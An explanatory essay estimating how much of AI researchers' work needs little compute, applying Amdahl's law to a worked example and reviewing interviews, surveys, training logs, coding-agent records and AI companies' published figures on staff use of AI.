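# How much of AI researchers' time goes to work that needs little compute

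## Which research tasks need little compute, and why their share matters

Companies that build large AI models need skilled labour and compute, the processing that AI chips do, for their research. A researcher with an idea for a better model reads what others have tried, writes code, trains a model to see whether the idea works, and studies the results. The training can tie up thousands of chips for weeks, but the researcher can do much of the other work on a laptop.

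The share of research work that needs little compute matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. Developers can copy an AI system as often as their hardware allows, so research labour could become plentiful much faster than chips do. Fast, cheap labour would speed up projects a great deal if they spend most of their time on reading, coding and analysis, but only a little if they spend most of it waiting for experiments to finish. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use AI, names compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

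A research task is compute-light if it needs little or no new chip time when a person does it. The definition specifies a person because an AI system uses chips even to read a paper or plan an experiment, and this processing (inference compute) may compete with the chip time that research runs need (experiment compute). Reading a paper still counts as compute-light when an AI system does it, because the task requires no experiment.

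### One project from idea to write-up

David Owen of the research organisation Epoch AI asked eight AI researchers and engineers to describe their daily work. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) groups their answers into six areas. Owen sorted the tasks by how easily AI might automate them rather than by compute use, but the descriptions are detailed enough to tell which tasks use compute.

A language model's attention mechanism lets each word draw on the words before it. In one kind of project that came up in the interviews, a researcher wants to replace this mechanism with a sparse version that uses only some of those words, and to find out whether the model still performs well.

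| Area of work | What the researcher does | Need for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Studying other work | Reads papers on sparse attention and the existing code | Light |
| Creating hypotheses | Picks a variant and predicts its effect | Light |
| Designing experiments | Writes the new code, makes it fast, fixes errors | Mixed |
| Running experiments | Books chips, launches the training run, watches it | Heavy, with labour alongside |
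| Analysing results | Compares results with the prediction, reads through the model's mistakes | Light, until a surprise calls for another run |
| Communication | Talks to colleagues, writes the paper | Light |

Debugging, which Owen places under experiment design, is the hardest task to label. One interviewee described tracking down why a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model, would not load. The researcher would first train on a single machine, without splitting the work across chips, and compare the result with what was expected. The next step was to scale up slowly or add one new element at a time, perhaps using a model design already known to work. Each test run is small, and between runs the researcher reads code and decides what to check next. Most debugging is therefore compute-light, though seldom compute-free, and the runs add up. Another interviewee expected about five rounds of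 debugging for one fairly complex method. Some faults also appear only when thousands of chips work together, so researchers can't debug them on one machine.

Making code faster can also need little compute. The researcher writes a correct version, times it, finds the slow part and rewrites it. The timing test has to run on the real hardware, but it can be short.

Researchers have to monitor experiments while the chips run. One interviewee described launching a batch of experiments and then making sure that none died from a cluster fault or an error midway. Monitoring seems compute-light in that it uses no chip time beyond the run's own, but the watcher cannot finish before the run does, even by reading the logs ten times as fast. Monitoring can also save compute. A researcher who catches a fatal error on the first day of a ten-day run rather than the last saves nine days of chip time. Scheduling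 large runs is similarly hard to classify. One participant kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and their timetable, which is laptop work that exists only because many jobs have to share the chips.

The mix of tasks varies a lot between researchers. Only two of the eight participants described organising and monitoring runs as separate tasks, and those who worked on small experiments barely mentioned them. For a researcher who studies small models, nearly all of the work may need little compute.

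### Four kinds of share

The share of research that is compute-light can be measured by working hours, calendar time, spending or the value of the results, and the answers can differ widely. Suppose the sparse-attention project takes one researcher thirty days, at $100 an hour. The researcher works eight hours a day for the first twenty days, then spends two hours a day overseeing the final training run, which lasts ten days. The chips cost $2,000 for the small test runs and $80,000 for the final one. These figures are hypothetical.

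| Step | Working hours | Days | Cost, labour and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and planning | 16 | 2 | $1,600 |
| Writing and debugging code | 80 | 10 | $8,000 |
| Waiting on small test runs | 16 | 2 | $3,600 |
| Final training run | 20 | 10 | $82,000 |
| Analysis and write-up | 48 | 6 | $4,800 |
| Total | 180 | 30 | $100,000 |

The steps that need little compute are reading and planning, coding done without the chips, and analysis and write-up. Together they account for 80% of the working hours and 60% of the days, but 14% of the money. The final run accounts for 11% of the hours, a third of the days and 82% of the money. The share of this project that needs little compute therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured in time or money.

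Value is harder to divide. Reading and planning cost $1,600, but if the researcher picks a variant that could never have worked, the other $98,400 buys very little. The final run is also necessary, since without it nobody would know whether the idea worked. Either step could be credited with all of the value, so dividing the value into shares is not much use. It is more useful to ask how much the result would improve with one more hour of planning or one more dollar of chips, though timesheets can't answer that. Owen's interviewees called planning vital but quick, and one stressed that automating a task could have a much larger or smaller effect than one would expect from the hours it takes.

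These distinctions matter because the evidence comes in different units. Interviews and surveys mostly measure hours worked and company accounts show spending, but a forecast of faster research needs estimates of calendar time.

### Amdahl's law

The usual way to calculate a speed-up from a share of time is to use a rule from computer engineering. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can use them, so the remaining parts limit how much faster the whole program can run. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI research.

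Let a project take one unit of time, and let a share s of that time go k times as fast. That part now takes s/k, and the rest still takes 1 − s. The project as a whole speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

In the example, s is 0.6, because eighteen of the thirty days are compute-light. If AI makes that work ten times as fast, the eighteen days shrink to 1.8. With the other twelve days unchanged, the project takes 13.8 days, a speed-up of 2.2. If AI makes the work a hundred times as fast, the project takes about 12.2 days. Even if the compute-light work took no time, twelve days would remain, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5.

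The share has to be measured in calendar time. With the share of working hours, 0.8, the formula gives a speed-up of 3.6 and a limit of 5, both wrong for this project because the final run takes few working hours but holds up the schedule for ten days.

The limit, 1/(1 − s), rises slowly at first and then steeply. It is 2.5 when s is 0.6, 5 when s is 0.8 and 10 when s is 0.9. Each further step towards full automation therefore raises the limit by more than the last, and Pistillo and colleagues expect this to push companies into automating the steps that people still do. They cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. The arithmetic is the same whether a project waits for people or for chips, but a company can hand a human step to an AI system, which it cannot do with a training run.

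The share also changes as the work speeds up. Speeding up compute-light work cut the project's schedule by more than half, to 13.8 days, and such work takes only 13% of that shorter schedule. Measuring the share only at that point could lead someone to underestimate how much the work matters. OpenAI expects the same shift in its own research, with the least automatable tasks taking a growing share of researchers' effort. Estimates of s from before and after the spread of coding agents therefore measure different things, and the earlier ones better show how much there was to gain from speeding up compute-light work.

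The formula holds only if the tasks happen one after another. Owen found that researchers instead move back and forth between tasks, and that a bug can set off a small research cycle of its own, with a hypothesis, a test and an analysis. Tasks also overlap. If a researcher codes the next experiment while the current one trains, coding faster doesn't finish the project sooner, because the current run still has to end first.

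A second condition is that no run has to wait for chips. If one project reaches its final run two weeks early, it may well find chips free. If every project in a company gets there early, runs have to queue, the ten-day step takes longer, and the number of runs the chips can complete starts to limit how fast projects finish.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the twelve days of runs stay the same. If better planning made some runs unnecessary, the project could beat the limit of 2.5, but faster researchers might also think of more things to test, which would add days. I would not read the 2.2 as a forecast, because it applies to one project with a fixed list of steps and chips on demand.

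### A list of tasks without hours

Applying the formula to a real laboratory requires a list of its research tasks, the time each takes and how much AI speeds each one up. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) supplies the list of tasks. O*NET is a database that describes the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, and economists use it to study automation. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", whose fifteen tasks are very broad. The first, for example, is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

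In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed a much finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks in six categories. In OpenAI's wording, the categories are decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Run", for instance, covers monitoring training and evaluation runs, maintaining large clusters, and keeping models available to users. Epoch AI split a task wherever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. It also tried to divide tasks finely where they call for research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing.

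Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing, and at 1 it is an occasional convenience. At 2 it speeds up parts of the task, but a person still does most of the work. At 3 it does large chunks under close direction, at 4 it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, and at 5 it does the whole task with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It also notes that the list describes human work, and that AI systems might skip some of it or make progress in quite different ways. For example, they may not need to write each other memos.

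The list does not weight tasks by hours, so we can't calculate s from it. If AI led 45 out of 60 tasks, the other 15 might take a tenth of researchers' time or most of it. We can't calculate k from a rating either, because a task at level 3 could be going twice as fast as before or twenty times as fast.

Epoch AI suggests filling these gaps by surveying researchers about how much AI speeds them up on each task, and by sorting AI usage logs by task. OpenAI has tried the second approach with the tokens (small units of text) that its coding agents process. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January 2026. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and run monitoring, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. But token counts are a poor measure of researchers' hours and a worse measure of value, since a decision about research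 direction can fit in a few sentences and commit a team for months. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic uses the 0–5 scale to publish the share of its research work at or above a given level. They object that such totals can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task.

How far AI can automate a task is a separate question from how much compute the task needs. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and web search, nine of the model's core contributors rated AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of development work on a scale from 1 to 5. Experimentation and monitoring scored 4, while the design of model architectures and learning algorithms, much of which a person can do on paper, scored 2. These are one team's ratings of its own work, but figures from OpenAI also suggest that AI can do much of the monitoring. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*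 (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs and fail at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. In the thirty-day project, an agent that took over all the monitoring would save the researcher twenty hours, but the project would still take thirty days unless the agent caught a fault that a person would have missed.

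## What researchers say about their time and what holds them back

Epoch AI's list of research tasks doesn't include the hours researchers spend on each one. The simplest way to find out is to ask them, and two studies come closest to doing that: Owen's eight interviews from 2024, and a 2022 survey in which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) asked more than four hundred AI researchers about the people, data and compute their projects needed.

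Only the interviews cover how researchers spend their time. The survey is about which resources are scarce, which can suggest a different answer, since a researcher may spend nearly the whole week on code and still gain more from extra chips than from an extra colleague.

### Eight accounts of the working day

Owen looked for people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, or who had similar experience. He found them through recent papers, professional contacts and referrals, and invited them directly. Three of the eight worked at large industry laboratories or had until recently. Two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a PhD.

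Four of the eight researchers had helped develop large language models, either at frontier companies or on leading open-source models. Three of them worked mainly on training and one on evaluation. The other four studied model design, the inner workings of models, or ways to improve a model after its main training. Two of the eight spent more time managing than doing research.

Each interview lasted an hour. Owen planned to spend ten to twenty minutes on the participant's typical day and main tasks, and the rest on predictions about automation and feedback on tests for AI agents. Even at twenty minutes each, the eight interviews would cover daily work for less than three hours in total.

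All eight participants described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One said that "Most positions in AI nowadays are a combination of research and engineering", and that people who do no engineering usually manage those who do. It is less clear how far this holds for senior staff. In the full report, Owen says engineering is a core part of the job in most cases, and that senior participants spent less time on it as they moved into management. In his shorter web summary, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), he calls it core in all cases. "Most cases" seems safer, since two participants were mostly managers.

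Owen based his finding that planning is vital but quick on six participants' accounts. He warned that planning is hard to time because it overlaps with reading and experiment design. Someone who works out the next experiment while fixing a bug would probably call that hour debugging, so planning may take up more of the week than the participants described.

Seven participants mentioned studying other people's work, usually in a literature review early in a project. Six talked about communication, mostly informal conversation with collaborators. They mentioned formal writing more as an afterthought, and one called it the easiest part. Another participant had fallen behind on answering informal questions about ongoing projects, and some of those questions were blocking other work.

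These numbers are counts of participants who raised a subject in an open conversation, so they are a poor guide to how many hours researchers spend on it. For example, the two participants who did not mention communication presumably also talk to their colleagues.

The lowest count, the two participants who treated running experiments as a separate task, matters most for frontier laboratories. Both did large-scale work, and a company that trains very large models may well have a higher proportion of such people. It may also leave the job to specialists, so that most of its researchers spend as little time on it as a graduate student does. The eight interviews can't show which is true.

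One participant said that much of the job in large-scale research was dealing with problems in big computing clusters, which research papers seldom mention. The same person pointed out that creating and curating datasets takes a lot of effort, although neither of the test tasks Owen showed participants involved this work.

### Three numbers that do not add up

Participants gave only a few figures, all while discussing automation. Owen described two kinds of task, implementing a well-defined experiment and fixing an error in code, and asked participants how much time they would save if AI could do such work.

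| Answer | Work in question | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Implementing and running well-defined experiments | One participant's working time |
| "Probably like 70%" | Debugging, if it includes everything after the code first fails | Another participant's coding time |
| "Hours or days" | Implementing well-defined experiments | A third participant's "multi-month project" |

These answers can't be meaningfully averaged, because each has a different denominator. The 70% is a share of coding time, so debugging would take 35% of that participant's week if coding takes half of it, and 56% if coding takes four-fifths. "Hours or days" can't be converted to a percentage without the length of the project. Three days would be less than 5% of a three-month project, which has about 65 working days. The answers also overlap, since much of implementing an experiment is debugging.

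None of the three figures measures work that needs little compute, either. The 60% figure leaves out reading and talking to colleagues, which need no compute, and includes running experiments, which does need it.

The gap between the high and low answers is still informative because Owen placed several participants on each side, five broadly with the 60% answer and three with "hours or days". The participant who said 60% had recently spent at least a month implementing different versions of sparse attention, almost exactly the task Owen described. The sceptics mostly thought research depends on harder and more open-ended work.

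The participant with the lowest estimate, "hours or days", also argued that researchers need to write new code themselves, because they learn from the decisions they make while writing it and can trace later failures back to those decisions. Someone with that view might spend weeks coding but want to hand over only a few days of it, so the estimate is weak evidence of how long that participant spends writing code.

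Owen calls such estimates approximate and speculative. He recommends measuring researchers' time "through screen recording or similar means", and one participant also suggested tracking it to find the problems that take longest. Screen recordings would give much better figures for working hours. To measure calendar time, an investigator would also need the record of training runs, because a recording of a researcher writing code while a job trains can't show whether the project could have progressed without that job.

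In the interviews, participants mentioned compute mostly as a possible obstacle to automation. Three thought that if AI agents needed a lot of compute to do research tasks, laboratories might prefer to use their spare compute for experiments and larger models.

### What researchers lacked in 2022

CSET asked researchers directly about shortages, to find out whether chips were what they lacked. The US government was then considering a national resource that would give more researchers access to chips.

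For the survey reported in *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024), CSET collected email addresses for 27,172 authors with US affiliations who had published in twenty leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Because academics dominate those venues, CSET added 3,894 people in industry AI jobs, whom it found through LinkedIn. CSET sent out the main survey in June 2022, and the median respondent took eight minutes to complete it.

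CSET received 410 complete and 123 partial responses. If everyone on the two lists got an invitation, fewer than one in fifty replied. Of those who finished, 274 worked in academia, 120 in industry and 14 in government. CSET collected another 47 responses by sharing the survey through networks of contacts, but left them out of its analysis. Including them would not have changed the core findings, according to CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, an online archive of the methods and extra results. This is mild reassurance at best, because the thousands of people who never replied might have answered differently.

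CSET asked each respondent about the project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field. It also asked what they would do with more money and what had driven AI progress in general.

| Question | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First priority if their project's budget doubled | 52% | About a fifth | About a fifth |
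| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

The 90% in the first row is less striking given CSET's wording, "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills", since few researchers would call those unimportant to their best work. Respondents also rated each factor separately, so they didn't have to choose between people and chips, and they could rate a factor as essential even if they had enough of it.

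The budget question is more useful because respondents had to choose between extra inputs. Just over half said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. This suggests that labour is scarcer than compute, but the way universities pay for chips may exaggerate the difference. About 82% of academics used machines on their own premises, compared with 52% of industry respondents. Researchers whose institutions have already bought machines may see little reason to spend new project money on more.

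CSET also asked how often respondents had rejected, revised or abandoned a project over the past two years because they lacked a resource. They had rejected and abandoned projects more often because they lacked data or available researchers than because they lacked compute. They had also revised projects more often because they lacked data than because they lacked compute, but there was no significant difference between researchers and compute.

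A lack of compute seems to have changed the size or design of projects more often than it stopped them. Of the respondents, 43% had never rejected a project because of insufficient compute, but 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. They might have used a smaller model or done fewer runs, for example. Researchers can make such changes and still work full-time, so a shortage of chips can be hard to detect in their working hours.

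Respondents credited compute more than anything else for the past decade of AI progress, but most of them ranked people first in their own work. These answers are consistent if much of the progress came from a small number of very large projects and most respondents worked on something else. Respondents also expected algorithms to matter more in the future. 53% strongly agreed that better algorithms would drive progress in the coming decade, compared with 31% who strongly agreed that they had done so in the past one.

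### The researchers who wanted more chips

Gelles and colleagues found that respondents who had used more GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on their most compute-intensive project were significantly more worried about having enough compute to contribute to future research. They also changed their plans more often for lack of compute. CSET reports that these heavier users were more likely than others to make compute their first priority if given a larger budget, though this doesn't mean that most of them put compute ahead of people.

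Few respondents worked at the scale of a frontier laboratory. CSET had so few people in its highest category, more than 500,000 GPU-hours, that it combined them with the next category, 50,001 to 500,000, for this analysis. A thousand chips use 50,000 GPU-hours in about two days and 500,000 in about three weeks. The survey therefore provides the weakest evidence about the researchers who matter most to forecasts of frontier AI.

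Light users' answers also need careful interpretation. In AIhub's interview *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita said they had expected researchers to rank compute above everything else. They came to think that academics with few chips had already moved into subfields and projects that need few. One respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things", and thought such areas held several lifetimes' worth of projects.

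If that explanation is right, researchers' lack of concern about compute results partly from having so little of it. A researcher with four chips picks a question they can answer with four chips, spends most of the project reading and coding, and then truthfully reports that chips are not the main problem. With a thousand chips, the same person might choose a different question and organise the week around long training runs. The share of research that needs little compute therefore depends on how many chips people have as well as on the nature of the work. Gelles and Kinoshita caution that more compute could still make new problems solvable.

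Some respondents did feel short of compute. Of the 85 who wrote a comment about a national research resource, 38 mentioned compute, and most of these saw a use for it. One complained that reviewers often reject papers for having too few experiments when the authors lacked the compute to run more. Eight others doubted that a compute-heavy approach would bring much progress, and one of them pointed to how much research people could do at much smaller scales.

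### How well this fits frontier laboratories

CSET finished its survey about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gelles and colleagues treated foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT, as an exception to their findings. They wrote that compute did limit progress on these models, though this affected only a small minority of AI researchers. But the share of accepted papers on foundation models at eight leading conferences rose from 2% in 2022 to 35% in 2024, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

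Most academics who study foundation models still work with few chips. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers, most of them from universities. Accepted papers typically used four GPUs, and a typical project had four active contributors and lasted 123 days. Four GPUs running continuously for that long would provide about 11,800 GPU-hours, which a thousand-chip cluster would provide in half a day. Many of these researchers study or adapt models that others have trained. Papers on the first stage of training, which takes the most compute, used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

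The same survey shows that published papers often understate the compute behind them. Hao and colleagues had GPU counts from both the paper and its first author for 140 papers. The first author reported more GPUs than the paper in 65 cases and fewer in 21. Respondents suggested that the extra GPUs had been used for experiments that were left out of the final version. Estimates of experiment compute based on papers will therefore tend to be too low, even for small projects.

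Other evidence from universities is similar. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. It also reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024. According to the same paper, the compute needed to train such models had been doubling about every five months, a rate at which it would have grown roughly 64-fold between CSET's survey and the end of 2024. Over about the same period, Hao and colleagues found that one to four GPUs remained the most common number in research projects.

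Frontier companies spend heavily on experiments because they have many plausible ideas to test, according to Epoch AI. It compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute at all three. Nearly everyone who trains models at such a company would probably count as a heavy user in CSET's survey. The survey's main finding, that people were scarcer than chips, is therefore a poor guide to these companies. Its finding about heavy users is more relevant, though it rests on fewer answers.

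A more recent study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven were research scientists at frontier companies and four had left such jobs. Compute came up in 11 interviews as a possible limit on progress towards automated AI research, while data came up in five. In ten interviews, participants described a trade-off between serving customers and doing research, since the same chips can't do both at once.

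A scientist at a frontier company also called human time "a very key constraint on progress", but expected this to change once models could judge their own answers well enough to improve without people. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five other researchers from leading AI companies considered a future with abundant AI labour and thought that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck.

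Field and colleagues asked mainly about the future, so the 11 mentions of compute don't measure how many people were short of chips in 2025. Their sample was also small and far from random. They invited 182 people and sought out some who had already written about self-improving AI. Still, nothing in their interviews suggests that frontier researchers saw compute as a minor concern.

### Since the arrival of coding agents

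Owen's interviews are out of date for a different reason, which is that coding agents now do much of the work his participants found slow. OpenAI reports that several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Before June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than the staff of its research organisation. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues report 5.7 for November.

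In 2024, the hours researchers spent on code were a reasonable measure of how much coding their projects needed. That no longer holds when one person can spend an hour instructing agents that then work all day. New interviews might show that engineering takes much less of researchers' time, even if laboratories produce far more code.

Agents also increase the amount of compute this work needs. OpenAI reports that the median researcher, ranked by agent use, consumed more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers. The researcher in the thirty-day example cost $800 for an eight-hour day. The comparison is rough, since that wage was hypothetical and OpenAI's own costs may be lower than its prices, but inference is no longer negligible beside the cost of labour.

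Between February and April 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how they divided their working time among activities and how heavily they used AI for each. The answers could have updated Owen's picture of the working day, but METR (2026) published results on productivity without a breakdown of hours. METR said it had collected more data than it could analyse.

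METR did publish its checks on the quality of the answers, and these suggest that people find the question hard. By far the most common problem was that the shares of working time added up to far too much. METR flagged an answer when even the lowest reading of its shares totaled at least 150%. Some of these respondents may have been careless, while others may have counted the same hour twice, for example when they wrote code while watching a training run or waiting for an agent. A questionnaire that asks for shares of time should therefore explain how to count such hours.

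Even accurate reports of researchers' hours would be harder to interpret now than in 2024. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. Building it without AI would have taken much longer, and it isn't very important to the project, so the researcher might never have built it. Researchers may now spend some of their coding time on work like this, and that time is a poor measure of what their projects need. Self-reports have also proved unreliable on a related question. In an earlier METR experiment, participants overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average.

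METR would like to repeat its survey inside major AI companies. It advises them to prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual staff, because they may judge the value of AI tools more objectively. That advice seems less sound for a survey of working hours, since a manager may not know whether an engineer spent Tuesday fixing a bug or waiting for a run.

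## What work records and AI laboratories' own accounts show

Surveys rely on researchers remembering or guessing how their week went, but records made during the work do not. Engineers keep logs of large training runs, coding agents save transcripts of their sessions, and a shared codebase stores the author and date of every change. AI companies also publish figures about their own staff. However, most of the recent records show what people do with AI, and it is hard to infer from that how they spend their hours.

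### Keeping large runs going

Two accounts from Meta show how much human labour a large training run can need. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta trained the language model OPT-175B on 992 chips, and Meta also released its engineers' logbook. Over two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. Each time, engineers paused the run, tested the machines to find the faulty ones, took those out of service and resumed from the last saved checkpoint. They also stepped in when training became unstable, for example by returning to an earlier checkpoint and making the model learn more slowly.

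OPT-175B needed a manual restart about every two days. Two years later, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unplanned. Software handled nearly all of them, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times, or once every 18 days. The comparison is slightly unfair to the OPT-175B team, because the Llama 3 figure excludes minor interventions. It also excludes the labour of building the recovery software.

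Automation on this scale does little to shorten a run. Meta's chips did useful training for more than 90% of the 54 days, so even perfect monitoring would have saved less than a tenth of that time.

### What coding records measure

Newer records come from coding agents. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR compared the time each person spent working with the agent each day to the time the same work would have taken without it.

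METR measured working time with AI in ten-minute windows. A window counted if the person had typed at least one message in it, and it counted only once even if several sessions were open. For the time without AI, METR had an AI model read a summary of each transcript and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful part of the output. METR told the model to ignore failed work, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

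By this measure, the agent made people between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. The person with the largest speedup averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5.

METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff had become. It compared the AI model's estimates with 34 human estimates, and the model's were higher in most cases. Staff also used the agent for work they would never have done by hand. One staff member reviewed eight sets of code changes and judged that 3.5 of them were work of this kind. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the estimated time that all eight would have taken without AI.

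The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same output would take sixteen hours of coding and four of meetings, so the researcher is 2.5 times as productive. This assumes that coding fills half the day with the agent. If coding filled half the day before the agent, the agent cuts those four hours to one, the old day's work takes five hours instead of eight, and the researcher is only 1.6 times as productive.

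Epoch AI applied a similar method to merged code, meaning changes that a team has accepted into its shared codebase. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each change would have taken one experienced engineer without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate.

| Quarter | Days with contributions | Worth 12 hours or more | Worth 24 hours or more |
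|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No engineer can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so the last column is good evidence that AI did a large part of the work on those days. The 2.0% at the start is only about two days, and the rise looks clearer from the second half of 2025. Even in the latest quarter, the work done was estimated at less than 12 hours on three-quarters of the days. The estimates are rough, since the highest of the three estimates for a typical change was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI, too, regards its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

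Merged code is a narrow record of research because it leaves out the papers someone read, the experiments that failed and the days when they wrote nothing. Codex is also a software product rather than a research project. These figures show AI taking over much of the coding, which mostly needs little compute, but they don't show how much of the research was coding.

### A proposal to track researchers' time

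Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose that companies directly measure how researchers allocate their time. This is one of the metrics for tracking the automation of AI research listed in their paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. Software would record activity on a researcher's screen, and an AI system could sort it into categories.

Eight of the categories are ordinary research activities, such as coding and debugging, experiment design, monitoring runs, analysis, reading and meetings. Three others cover directing AI coding assistants, reviewing what they produce, and fixing their mistakes. Companies would report the mean and median share of time spent on each category and track both over the years. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift of hours from the ordinary research activities to the work with AI as strong evidence of automation.

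Such data would come close to giving the share of working hours that needs little compute. In METR's survey, people's shares of time often added up to far more than 100%. The software could avoid this problem by assigning each minute to only one activity. The data would still miss some of what Chan and colleagues mention, such as thinking about a problem away from the office and the greater mental effort that an hour of reviewing AI output may take.

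Chan and colleagues rate the idea as moderately feasible. Someone still has to write the software, employees may object to it on privacy grounds, and a detailed breakdown could reveal a company's priorities to its competitors. Neither OpenAI's account of its research nor Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* includes such a breakdown. OpenAI comes closest by sorting tokens by research phase, but this covers only the agents' work, not people's.

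### Anthropic's figures on its own staff

Anthropic's first detailed published figures on its staff's use of AI came from an August 2025 study, in which it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed their use of Claude Code. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that 55% of respondents used Claude every day for debugging, 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for building new features.

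These percentages are shares of people, not of working time. Someone who asks Claude about one error message each morning counts as a daily user for debugging, as does someone who debugs with it all day. A low percentage doesn't mean that a task takes little time, either. Few people used Claude daily for high-level design and planning, which Anthropic attributed to staff keeping that work for themselves. The sample also included product teams, so the results don't describe AI researchers in particular.

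Respondents said they used Claude in 59% of their work, and that 27% of this assisted work would not have been done without it. They gave as examples data dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. If both percentages refer to working time, about 16% of their working time went to tasks they would have skipped without Claude.

Anthropic also asked how Claude affected each type of task. In almost every category, people reported spending somewhat less time and producing much more, so a large increase in output can leave the division of the working day nearly unchanged. Some spent much longer, often because they had to clean up Claude's code or work out what it did. Anthropic could not tell whether people used the saved time for more engineering, for checking Claude's output or for something outside work.

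By 2026 the increase was much larger. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. It says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

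Anthropic's estimates for research as a whole are lower still. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, with people supervising. It is hard to convert that share into a speedup. If the work Claude led had once taken 26% of staff time and now took none, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast, before counting Claude's help with the other 74%.

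### How far self-reports can err

The fourfold estimate from Anthropic's poll depends on people imagining their work without AI, which they do badly. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. They thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

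METR started a second trial that August, with newer tools and 57 developers. This time, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the new recruits. Neither result clearly rules out zero effect. METR thinks the real gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to give up AI for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% said they had left out some tasks for this reason. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

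Some developers in the second trial also had trouble reporting how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. This overlap is a problem for any study of working hours, even one that doesn't rely on memory.

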